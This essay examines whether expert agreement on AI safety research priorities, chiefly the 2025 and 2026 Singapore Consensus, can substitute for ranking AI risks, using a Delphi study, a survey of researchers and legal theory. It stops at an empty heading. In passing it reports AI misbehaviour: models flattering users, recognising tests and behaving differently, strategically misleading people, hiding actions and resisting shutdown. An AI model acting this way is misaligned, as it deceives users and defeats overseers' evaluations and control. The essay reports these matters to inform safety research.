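# Expert agreement on AI safety research priorities as an alternative to ranking AI risks

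## What is the difference between ranking AI risks and agreeing on AI safety research?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes testing AI models before release, developing training methods that make them behave as their developers intend, and monitoring systems already in use. Computer scientists do much of this work, alongside security specialists, lawyers, economists and psychologists. These researchers disagree about which harms deserve the most attention. Some worry mainly about discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, which AI systems already cause, while others are more concerned that AI could help people develop biological weapons or escape human control.

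One response to this disagreement is to ask experts to rank the risks. Another is to leave the ranking open and ask what they want studied, since people who disagree about which harm is worst may still agree on which questions need answers. The best-known attempt at the second approach is the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that an international group of scientists drafted around a conference in 2025 and revised in 2026. The value of such an agreement depends on what its signatories agreed to and how much they disagreed about the risks beforehand.

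### Hazards, risks and research agendas

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI (systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks), defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause loss of life, injury, social disruption or environmental damage. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a chatbot that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how likely someone is to use the explanation, whether they would succeed, and how many people would die. Experts who agree on a full list of hazards can therefore still disagree about how large each risk is.

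A risk ranking orders hazards by how likely and how severe people judge the harm to be. Regulators can use it to decide which uses of AI to restrict, and companies can use it to decide which failures to guard against first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to order risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 50% chance of losing $200 million deserve equal effort, because the expected loss is $100 million in both cases. The rule is hard to apply to many AI hazards because nobody has a record of past events from which to estimate a probability such as that 1%.

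A research agenda is an ordered or unordered list of questions or methods that its authors want studied. It helps funders decide which grants to offer, laboratories decide which projects to staff, and doctoral students decide what to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, is arranged by area of work, with the evaluation of systems and the assessment of loss-of-control risk under one heading. A scientist can endorse that arrangement without any view on whether loss of control is more likely than mass unemployment.

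A ranking of AI risks and a research agenda cannot replace each other. A research budget has to take account of tractability (how much progress a given sum would buy) as well as importance (how much solving the problem would reduce harm), and a ranking by severity covers only part of importance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, since they asked what could go wrong and who should act, but not which risks would be easiest to reduce. They point out that a danger that looks catastrophic and that nobody knows how to mitigate may call for limits on deployment, while a moderate danger with a cheap fix may call for prompt spending. Some research is meant solely to establish how large a risk is, so the agenda for that research has to come before the ranking.

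### Three ways of collecting expert judgement

For many international documents on AI safety, a small group writes a draft, other participants comment, and the writers revise it until the people named on it can accept the result. This suits complicated material because participants can negotiate wording and add qualifications. However, readers can't tell whether everyone strongly supported a sentence or half the participants merely tolerated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, is more open about disagreement than most. Its conclusion records that contributors differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate, but largely agree on the core findings.

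In a one-round survey, each expert answers the same questions once, separately. The answers can be counted, which reveals disagreements that a drafted text would hide. However, respondents don't see each other's reasons, and they can't correct their answers if they misread a question. The results also depend heavily on who replies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used this format with 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that a person gives to an existential catastrophe from AI). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also used a survey to collect expert ratings of research areas.

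In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and written reasons over several anonymous rounds. After each round, the researchers share the spread of ratings and the anonymized reasons, and each expert may revise their ratings or keep them. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and exchanging reasons resolves disagreements that arose only because experts read a definition differently. The disagreement that remains after the last round should be closer to real disagreement. MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the 2026 study's co-authors work, describes Delphi as a process that moves towards clearer areas of agreement and disagreement, which is more accurate than the common description of it as a way to produce consensus.

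### A list, an order and a budget

Experts can agree on which topics deserve research, on the order of priority, or on how much money each topic should get, and each of these is a stronger form of agreement than the one before. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two advisers, one from computer security and one from civil-rights law. Both think it should fund tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, audits of hiring software for discrimination, and methods for shutting down a system that resists shutdown. When the foundation asks which topic comes first, the security specialist picks the weapons tests and the lawyer picks the audits. They eventually agree to put weapons tests first, audits second and shutdown methods third. Even then, one proposes to split the money $8 million, $1 million and $1 million, while the other proposes $4 million, $3 million and $3 million.

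Agreeing on a list of research topics is easier than agreeing on a ranking or a budget, because a drafting group can meet an objection by adding an item, and nobody has to give anything up. In a ranking, moving one topic up moves another down. A budget also requires agreement on how much more money one topic should get than another. Agreement on a budget does not always imply agreement on a ranking, since two advisers could accept the same division of money while one thinks a topic is vital but cheap to study and the other thinks it is minor but expensive. Lists, rankings and budgets still form a rough scale of commitment, and headlines announcing "consensus" on AI safety research seldom make clear which of the three the experts agreed on.

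### How far experts disagree about the risks

The 2026 Delphi study is the most detailed attempt so far to rank AI risks. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

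The severity scale had five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among them to show how likely each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. A written key defined the levels for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to democratic norms. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. For financial loss, "severe" stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss had no level. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels do not match well across areas. For instance, authoritarian lock-in shares the top level with a million deaths, although it may be far worse.

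The study's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Losses of $100 billion are enough to count as catastrophic, so the term does not mean human extinction here.

To get a single score for each risk, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5 and average the experts' distributions. An expert who splits the points evenly between "substantial" and "severe" produces a score of 3.5, which is about where the top five risks ended up:

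| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, 2025–2030 (95% interval) | Experts claiming knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

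Three of the five risks tie on mean severity at two decimal places, and only 0.05 of a point separates the top from the bottom. The intervals for chance of catastrophe, which show roughly how far the panel's average might shift with another similar group of experts, all overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%. Overlap does not prove that two risks are equal, and false information does look less likely to turn catastrophic than dangerous capabilities. But the order of neighbouring risks is unreliable, and it also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics ties for first by mean severity but ranks fourth by chance of catastrophe.

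Partly different groups of people also rated each risk. Those who rated dangerous capabilities had volunteered as knowledgeable about that subject, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially alarmed about their own subject. If specialists in some subjects are more alarmed than those in others, that will appear in the ranking as a difference between risks.

The ranking also depends on what others are expected to do. The experts rated each risk a second time, assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 12% for dangerous capabilities. Environmental harm, which had not been among the top five for severity, was also at 12%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so each expert may have pictured different policies.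 Even so, a ranking that changes this much with expected mitigation is hard to use as a fixed guide to spending.

All 272 experts were asked which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random picks would give each risk 12.5%, so the top risk drew about twice the support expected by chance, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth on this question and twentieth by severity, so the study produced two rather different rankings.

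The published results do not show whether the experts converged on severity over the three rounds. Saeri and colleagues set a consensus threshold only for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. It required 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it (their supplement gives 50% for the latter figure). They argue, fairly, that such a threshold does not suit probability distributions, but they do not report how much the severity ratings moved between rounds. The experts' comments show that one participant raised the vulnerability of schools and universities from minimal to high after reading what others had written, while another read the comments on a different risk and kept the same view.

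The researchers report that the panel's typical scores cluster around "substantial", but that experts still disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is. They disagree most about hazards without historical precedent, such as AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human ones. On that hazard, one expert expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours and be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Another round of ratings would probably not have led these two experts to agree.

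Saeri and colleagues also don't give separate severity ratings by discipline, such as for lawyers and computer scientists. They tabulate their experts by region, gender, type of employer and the risks they claimed to know. Among those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. The data are public, so others can test some of these differences, but the published ranking averages the answers of people whose training may have led them to read the questions quite differently.

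Field's survey bears more directly on why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again.

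The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field labels "AI as a controllable tool", respondents who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents who believed that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who held the "tool" view were more likely to want faster development. The clusters group answers rather than people, and many respondents must have held a mixture of the two views, because Field linked any two statements whose correlation reached 0.25, which is modest.

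The groups differed widely on some statements. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry respondents 3.57. On whether we can always turn AIs off, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71. The safety researchers' averages are uncertain because there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. The survey's response rate was 10%, so it is better evidence that these two patterns of thought exist than of how many experts hold either.

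Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to considered disagreement. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less inclined to call the risks overstated. The support for this explanation is thin. The correlation is weak (−0.23), and it could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The reading passages changed opinions very little, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether learning more would change people's minds. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

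The survey figures most relevant to research depend less on which cluster respondents belong to. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly with that statement about safety work, with an average score of 1.86 compared with 2.29 among academics. So people can think the danger is exaggerated and still want research on it. An agreement on research needs this combination, though favouring safety work in general is very different from having a view on which work to fund.

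### Four tests of a robust agreement

An agreement on research is robust if it holds when something changes. Four changes are worth trying, and an agreement may well hold under only some of them.

A list of research priorities can win support because nobody had to choose among its items. Asking the signatories separately which items come first, or how they would divide a sum of money, and then comparing their answers would test this. If most people's top few items coincide, a funder can act on those items even without perfect agreement. If the answers vary as widely as the Delphi panel's top three concerns did, the list shows a range of interests but gives little help with choosing among them.

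An agreement should hold up when the participants change, because the choice of whom to invite strongly influences the result. A panel of Field's safety researchers would have dismissed the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, and a panel of the industry respondents would have leaned towards it. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts whose region is known came from Europe or North America. An agreement passes this test if people from other disciplines, countries and employers arrive at much the same priorities when they start from scratch. Showing newcomers the finished text and asking whether they object is a far weaker check, because most people won't object to a list that looks reasonable.

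The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that, between the report's first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. New evidence of this kind ought to alter some research priorities. The signatories of a robust agreement would revise it in roughly the same direction, rather than each treating the evidence as proof of what they already thought. An agreement can also seem robust because its items are too general for any finding to count against them, so an agenda that never changes should get no credit for stability until someone has checked whether it could have changed.

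One test of agreement is whether people act on it when that means giving something up. Signing a statement that a topic deserves study takes little sacrifice, but a funder may have to close one programme to pay for another, and a company may have to delay a release until the results are in. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. That developer can sincerely endorse research on dangerous capabilities and still decline to wait for it. The evidence for this test is what signatories did afterwards with money, time and access to their models. Many people who sign research agendas are academics with no say over a company's release dates, so inaction by a company that never signed is not evidence of whether the signatories meant what they wrote.

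## What does the Singapore Consensus say, and how was it reached?

The Singapore Consensus lists topics for technical research on AI safety. Its three parts cover assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems that people already use. The writers collected the topics from agendas that governments, companies and academics had already published. They discussed a draft with more than a hundred people in Singapore in April 2025 and then revised it. A second edition followed another meeting in May 2026.

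### How the writers produced the 2025 text

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began with a planning committee of eight scientists. Dawn Song and Stuart Russell work at the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark at MIT. Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Luke Ong at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Chinese and American scientists therefore had a say in the document from the first draft. None of the eight listed a company or government affiliation, but two of the five people who coordinated the writing were officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the country's digital sector.

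The committee's main source was the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and which sums up what scientists know. The Consensus lists what they still need to find out, and each part refers to the matching chapter of the report. The committee also took research proposals from about a dozen other publications, including agendas by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and several academic surveys of open problems. Another source was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Saeri and colleagues later used in their attempt to rank risks.

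Many of the same people worked on the Consensus and its sources. Sören Mindermann, one of the writing coordinators, also listed the *International AI Safety Report* as an affiliation. Bengio, Song and Mindermann helped write a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, which the committee used as a source. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the match between the Consensus and the report weak evidence that the priorities are right. People who started from different sources might have produced a different list.

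The committee sent its draft to all the conference participants for comment. More than 100 people from 11 countries then met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss it. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers updated the text several times. The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the result twelve days after the meeting, on 8 May, in a notice titled *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). That left little time to settle disagreements among a hundred people, so much of the final structure probably came from the committee's draft.

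Song and colleagues did not use the Delphi method for their own agenda, though they list it among techniques that are often used in other safety-critical fields but seldom in AI risk assessment.

### What a contributor's name means

The Singapore Consensus includes no vote, ratings or record of dissent. It describes itself as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus" but doesn't define how broad the support for a topic had to be. A reader therefore can't tell whether 95 participants supported a topic or 55 did, or whether most had no opinion on it.

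The document names about a hundred contributors. They include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and people from government AI institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and from several Chinese universities and laboratories. Their views on AI risk also differ. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence is better known for her work on algorithmic bias.

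According to a note beside the names, contributors express their views as individuals and do not necessarily speak for their employers. The participation of two OpenAI researchers does not commit OpenAI to fund any of the research or act on its results. It is less clear what the researchers themselves endorsed, because Song and colleagues say that the people listed contributed to the process but do not say that each of them supports every topic. Someone who argued unsuccessfully against a passage could still be listed. The names are good evidence that these people were willing to be associated with the document as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with any single item in it.

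The organisers' descriptions of the text vary in strength. The Singapore Conference on AI's web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable", which is agreement on a list. IMDA officials, in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, wrote that the text reflects the shared priorities of more than 100 experts. By the second meeting, IMDA (2026) was describing its contents as the research problems "considered to be of highest priority". That implies a ranking, but nothing in the published process established one.

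The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, is more open about disagreement. Its conclusion reports a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. These statements are consistent if the contributors agreed that the topics deserve study but disagreed about which should come first.

### What is on the agenda

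The part on risk assessment is mainly about measurement. One topic is the uplift study, in which researchers give the same task to two groups of people, only one of which has access to an AI system, and compare the results. If the group with access does much better at planning a cyberattack, for example, the system has given them uplift. Such studies can replace some guesswork about how dangerous a model is, although a laboratory task only roughly approximates a real attack.

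Song and colleagues also want better methods for checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They note that simple choices in how researchers set up tests of an AI system's values can lead to very different results. A developer could then choose, perhaps without realising it, a test on which its model looks safe. A third topic is secure facilities for outside auditors. Ideally, these would be double-blind, so that the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see exactly which tests the auditor runs. This would protect the company's trade secrets while giving the auditor a realistic test.

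The part on development follows the steps of conventional safety engineering, in which engineers specify how a system should behave, build it, and check whether it meets the specification. The first step is already difficult for AI. If a company trains a chatbot to give answers that users approve of, the chatbot may learn to agree with their opinions, because agreement earns approval. The developer wanted helpful answers but measured approval, which is slightly different. The agenda calls for better ways to find such gaps before models learn to exploit them.

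Another topic in this part is how to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Song and colleagues report that users can often undo such a model's safety training with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material. They also want work on formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system has a given property. A proof gives certainty as long as its assumptions hold, but nobody can yet produce one for the behaviour of a large language model. The agenda includes both topics without comparing them, although research on open-weight safeguards could help within a year or two, while any benefit from formal verification is uncertain and further off.

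In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, the part on control deals with AI systems after release. It covers ways to detect unexpected behavior and intervene, including in future systems that might resist intervention. It also covers tools for tracking how AI spreads through society, such as shared records of serious incidents and methods for identifying AI-generated images. A single paragraph at the end deals with societal resilience, the capacity of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse.

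Most entries describe a problem, mention the limits of existing methods and suggest directions for further work. They give no costs and seldom state what result would count as success. A funder can use them to check whether a proposal fits the field's concerns, but they are less help in choosing between proposals that fit, because the Consensus does not compare topics by importance or tractability.

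### How the writers avoided a dispute about risks

The Singapore Consensus covers technical research but not research on AI policy. This leaves out some of the most divisive questions, such as whether governments should license large models or ban certain uses. Two scientists who disagree about a ban can still agree that better tests would be useful. The exclusion also limits which experts can contribute much. Song and colleagues do not dismiss policy, since they accept that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

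They took a similar approach to vocabulary. Participants used the same words in different ways, and arguments about definitions in this field are often arguments about risk. The Singapore Consensus therefore includes a glossary of how it uses each term, and states that it does not claim its definitions are better than others. "Alignment", for example, covers making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, although the document notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. It adds that scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

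That wording suits both outlooks that Field found in his survey. Respondents who see AI as a controllable tool can read alignment as the ordinary engineering task of making a product work properly, while those who expect AI systems to develop drives of their own can read it as a first step towards controlling those drives. Both groups could support the same experiment on a model's behaviour, though they would probably disagree about what a good result proved.

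Perhaps the most important choice was to group topics by stage of work instead of by hazard. The section on field tests lists deepfakes, employment, inequality, privacy and mental health as subjects for study, and a few lines later describes experiments on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. An economist worried about wages and a biosecurity specialist can both find their work there. If each hazard had its own chapter, they might have argued over the chapters' order and length.

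The boundaries between the stages are loose. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to development or control, depending on whether it counts as part of the system. This hardly matters for a research agenda, because scientists can build the filter without deciding which stage it belongs to. It would matter more in a budget, where two programmes might each expect the other to pay.

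The Singapore Consensus also highlights research that competing companies and countries can share without giving away much of an advantage, such as records of serious accidents. This gave participants from rival organisations some topics they could support.

The *Singapore Consensus* does not entirely avoid the dispute over loss of control. It quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on the range of expert opinion. Some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Song and colleagues conclude from this disagreement that the field needs better ways to assess the risk.

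This is a fair response, since better measurement could narrow the gap. A sceptic might expect the studies to show that the danger is small, and someone more worried might expect the opposite, so both have a reason to want the studies done. However, under the agenda neither has to state in advance which findings would change their mind.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again had more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The procedure was much the same. The writers updated the 2025 text, sent it to a steering committee and the participants, and revised it over several rounds. They seem to have taken longer than the first time, since the companion report on AI agents cites material dated 12 June, more than three weeks after the meeting.

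The 14-member steering committee included all eight members of the 2025 planning committee, and at least four of the six newcomers had contributed to the first edition. This made it easier to keep the document consistent, but it limits what the second edition can show about how widely the priorities are shared. Participants responded to an existing text under largely the same leadership, rather than drawing up a new list to compare with the old one.

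| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| Main parts | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Open-weight models | A passage in the section on robustness | A section of their own |
| AI agents | Passages in several sections | Three sections and a companion report |
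| Order of topics | None | Three priorities called critical, the rest unranked |
| Disagreement acknowledged | How likely loss of control is | How to prioritise the research |

The second edition of the Singapore Consensus still excludes policy research, focuses on general-purpose AI and is organised mainly by stages of work. It also keeps almost the whole glossary. Each section now opens with a short summary of recent developments, the strengths of the approach and its remaining difficulties, which makes the report more useful to a reader deciding what to fund.

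The discussion of societal resilience grew from one paragraph to a full part. The updated Singapore Consensus explains that incidents of misuse and malfunction increased over the year despite efforts to prevent them, so society has to prepare for failures as well as try to stop them. The new part covers preparation for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, systems for reporting incidents, and public understanding of AI-generated scams and propaganda. It also has a section on infrastructure for AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement), such as digital credentials that identify which agent took an action. Some of the material, including the tracking of AI-generated content, comes from the old control part.

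The 2026 agenda also adds work on AI systems that companies use internally, whether or not they later release them. Companies increasingly use such systems to write code, run experiments and check other models. A test just before public release could come too late for hazards that arise inside the company. The agenda calls for measures of how much AI research companies have automated and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated work on capabilities. It also suggests secure ways for outside authorities to learn about regulated internal uses.

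Several topics from the 2025 edition no longer have their own sections. These include the science of measurement, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to test whether a safety method can detect it), making precise edits to a finished model, and preventing others from copying a model's abilities. Some of the measurement material is now in the section on evaluations, and work on stopping a misbehaving system now appears mainly in the companion report on agents.

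The writers do not explain why they removed these topics. They may have wanted a shorter text, or they may have lost confidence in some of the research. One removal looks like ordinary editing, because the introduction to the development part still mentions precise model editing even though the section on it is gone. A researcher in that area can't tell from the removal whether the contributors now consider the work less valuable.

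The Singapore Consensus calls three priorities critical, which is a small step from a list towards a ranking. It also says that improving tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, and that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be especially important in the coming months. These comments on timing could help a funder decide what to start first, but an urgent problem doesn't necessarily deserve the largest share of the money. The Singapore Consensus does not report how many contributors supported either the three critical priorities or the comments on timing.

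### Hazards as an organising principle

In the 2026 edition, each of the four parts opens with a summary of recent developments, and many of the entries concern particular hazards. The risk-assessment part, for example, opens with cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to users. Each entry describes what has changed since 2025 and then refers to the relevant research topics. Readers can now start from a hazard and find the research that bears on it, which was hard in the first edition.

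The entry on biological weapons reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of misuse risk from their models, and that others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights. It concludes that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. It calls for safer open-weight models and better studies of how such misuse might happen, including uplift studies. The 2025 text already included both kinds of research, but the second edition adds the judgement that an attack may be possible soon, which makes them seem urgent.

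Such judgements are harder to agree on than research topics. A participant in 2025 could support uplift studies without any opinion on how soon an attack might happen. In 2026, that person's name appeared on a document with an estimate, though a vague one, since "months or years" covers a wide range and "may be possible" is not a probability. The entry on cyberattacks is more definite. It says scientists broadly expect the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to spread to other models and cause disruption within months, but it cites no survey to support this claim about scientific opinion.

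A note near the beginning regroups the research by seven policy areas. One area, keeping AI systems under human control, includes tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests (from the part on risk assessment), ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems (from the part on control), and measures of automated AI research (from the part on resilience). A government official can therefore start from a policy problem and find relevant research in three of the four parts. The Singapore Consensus also identifies needs common to all seven areas, including secure access for outside testers, shared incident reporting and agreed risk thresholds, although participants can agree that thresholds are necessary without agreeing where to set them.

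The Singapore Consensus still excluded policy research from its scope, but it increasingly addressed policymakers. Its conclusion asks governments to establish ways of getting more information from AI developers and argues that an adversarial race between major powers would not serve any country's population. A contributor could agree with all the technical topics and still reject the argument about a race.

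Hazards play the largest role in the companion report on agents, which opens with a table that matches each of ten hazards with a principle for reducing it. One hazard is that an agent gains more access than its task requires. The matching principle is "least privilege", which means giving the agent only the permissions it needs at that moment. An agent booking a flight should be able to use a travel site and a payment card, but it doesn't need to read every file on the computer. Another hazard is that nobody can establish what an agent did, and the matching principle is to keep records that the agent can't alter.

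As evidence of agreement, the companion report instead uses principles that companies, governments and researchers had adopted or recommended independently. On least privilege, for instance, it identifies similar recommendations from Singaporean and Chinese government bodies and similar controls at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Such controls are stronger evidence than a name on a list of contributors, because companies spend money to build them into products. The sources may still have copied from one another, and least privilege was standard practice in computer security long before AI agents. The report calls its findings exploratory and notes that there is less agreement on agents than in more established areas.

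The companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. It also leaves out agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue harmful goals effectively. This kind of hazard sharply divided the Delphi panel, so agreement on it would have been especially hard to reach. The companion report therefore shows that experts can organise an agreement around hazards that resemble familiar problems in computer security, but it provides little evidence that the same approach would work for the most disputed hazards.

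### Did new evidence change the agenda?

Some changes between the editions do follow from new findings. During the year, researchers found that some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, examined a recent Anthropic model and concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. The 2025 edition mentioned this problem only briefly, but the 2026 edition treats it as a major obstacle to risk assessment and calls for tests that models can't easily distinguish from normal use.

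Research on training data gained support because of a positive result. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported mixed evidence on whether removing harmful material before training makes a model safer. The 2026 writers cite an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. The writers now consider careful selection of training data one of the best available protections for open-weight models, but say nobody yet knows which abilities it works for.

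The writers also became more doubtful about some research. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that studying a model's internal workings offers a unique way to assess how it processes information. The 2026 writers consider it unclear how much practical value this work adds beyond simpler methods. They are also more cautious about using AI systems to supervise more capable ones, and warn that companies could use these methods to build systems that people can no longer monitor reliably. Some contributors work in these areas, so a purely diplomatic document would probably have left out such criticism.

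The agenda changed less in response to good news. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that leading models now make fewer false statements by mistake, but it still gives truthfulness its own section. That may be justified, because it also describes cases in which models misled people strategically. But if problems can easily gain space in the agenda and rarely lose it, the agenda will become less useful for deciding where to spend money.

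The text changed, and many of the changes are clearly linked to evidence. But nobody recorded the contributors' individual views in either year, so we don't know whether those views moved in the same direction as the text, as a robust agreement would require. Some contributors may have welcomed the greater emphasis on biological weapons, while others may have accepted it in return for a longer part on resilience.

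The treatment of loss of control is a reason for caution. The 2025 section on this risk stated clearly that experts disagree on how likely it is. The 2026 section omits this statement. It describes new experiments on individual abilities that could contribute to a loss of control and reports "credible fears in the scientific community" about autonomous agents spreading online, though it repeats the assessment that current systems are not capable enough to cause a full loss of control. The Delphi panel's answers from late 2025 show that experts still disagreed.

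## Why can people who disagree about risks agree about research?

The contributors to the Singapore Consensus held very different views on loss of control, yet they endorsed the same research topics. Two arguments help explain this. One, from legal theory, is that people can support the same decision for different reasons without settling which reason is right. The other, from international relations, is that rivals who distrust each other will share some kinds of work because each of them gains by it. The first argument deals with differences of belief and the second with conflicts of interest, so people with different beliefs might agree on a research project that rivals would not share, or the reverse.

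### Agreement without shared reasons

Judges on the same court have to decide many cases quickly, although they may disagree about equality, liberty or the purpose of punishment. Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, explains that they agree on who wins and on a narrow reason for the result, and leave open the general theory that would justify both. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. It also occurs outside the courts. Supporters of a law to protect endangered species can all vote for it even if one believes that people have duties to nature, another wants to keep ecosystems stable, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

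People can support the same research for different reasons. Suppose a team wants to develop tamper-proof records of everything an AI agent does. An employment lawyer may want such records so that job applicants can prove in court that the agent wrongly rejected them. A scientist who fears that AI systems will escape human control may want them in order to catch an agent that hides its actions. Neither has to persuade the other about the risks before the team can start.

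Sunstein's fullest legal example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members wrote guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but its members disagreed about the order. A ranking could also have pushed sentences upwards, if members kept insisting that the crime under discussion was worse than the ones already on the list. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was no evidence on how small changes in punishment affect crime. So the commission adopted neither theory. It started from the average sentences judges had given in the past, and gave specific reasons wherever it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, a member of the commission who later joined the Supreme Court, suggested that anyone who doubted the need for this should try ranking all crimes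 and then compare the result with their friends' rankings.

People who rank AI risks have both of the commission's problems, since they disagree about the order and have few past events to calculate from. But they can't easily copy its solution, because the commission had a long record of past sentences that its members could accept as a starting point without thinking them ideal. A funder of AI research could start from the average of past grants, but nobody knows whether those grants went to the work that prevents the most harm. Even a starting point that people agree on can be a bad one. Sunstein sees this weakness in the guidelines themselves, because past sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice.

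### How specific the agreement has to be

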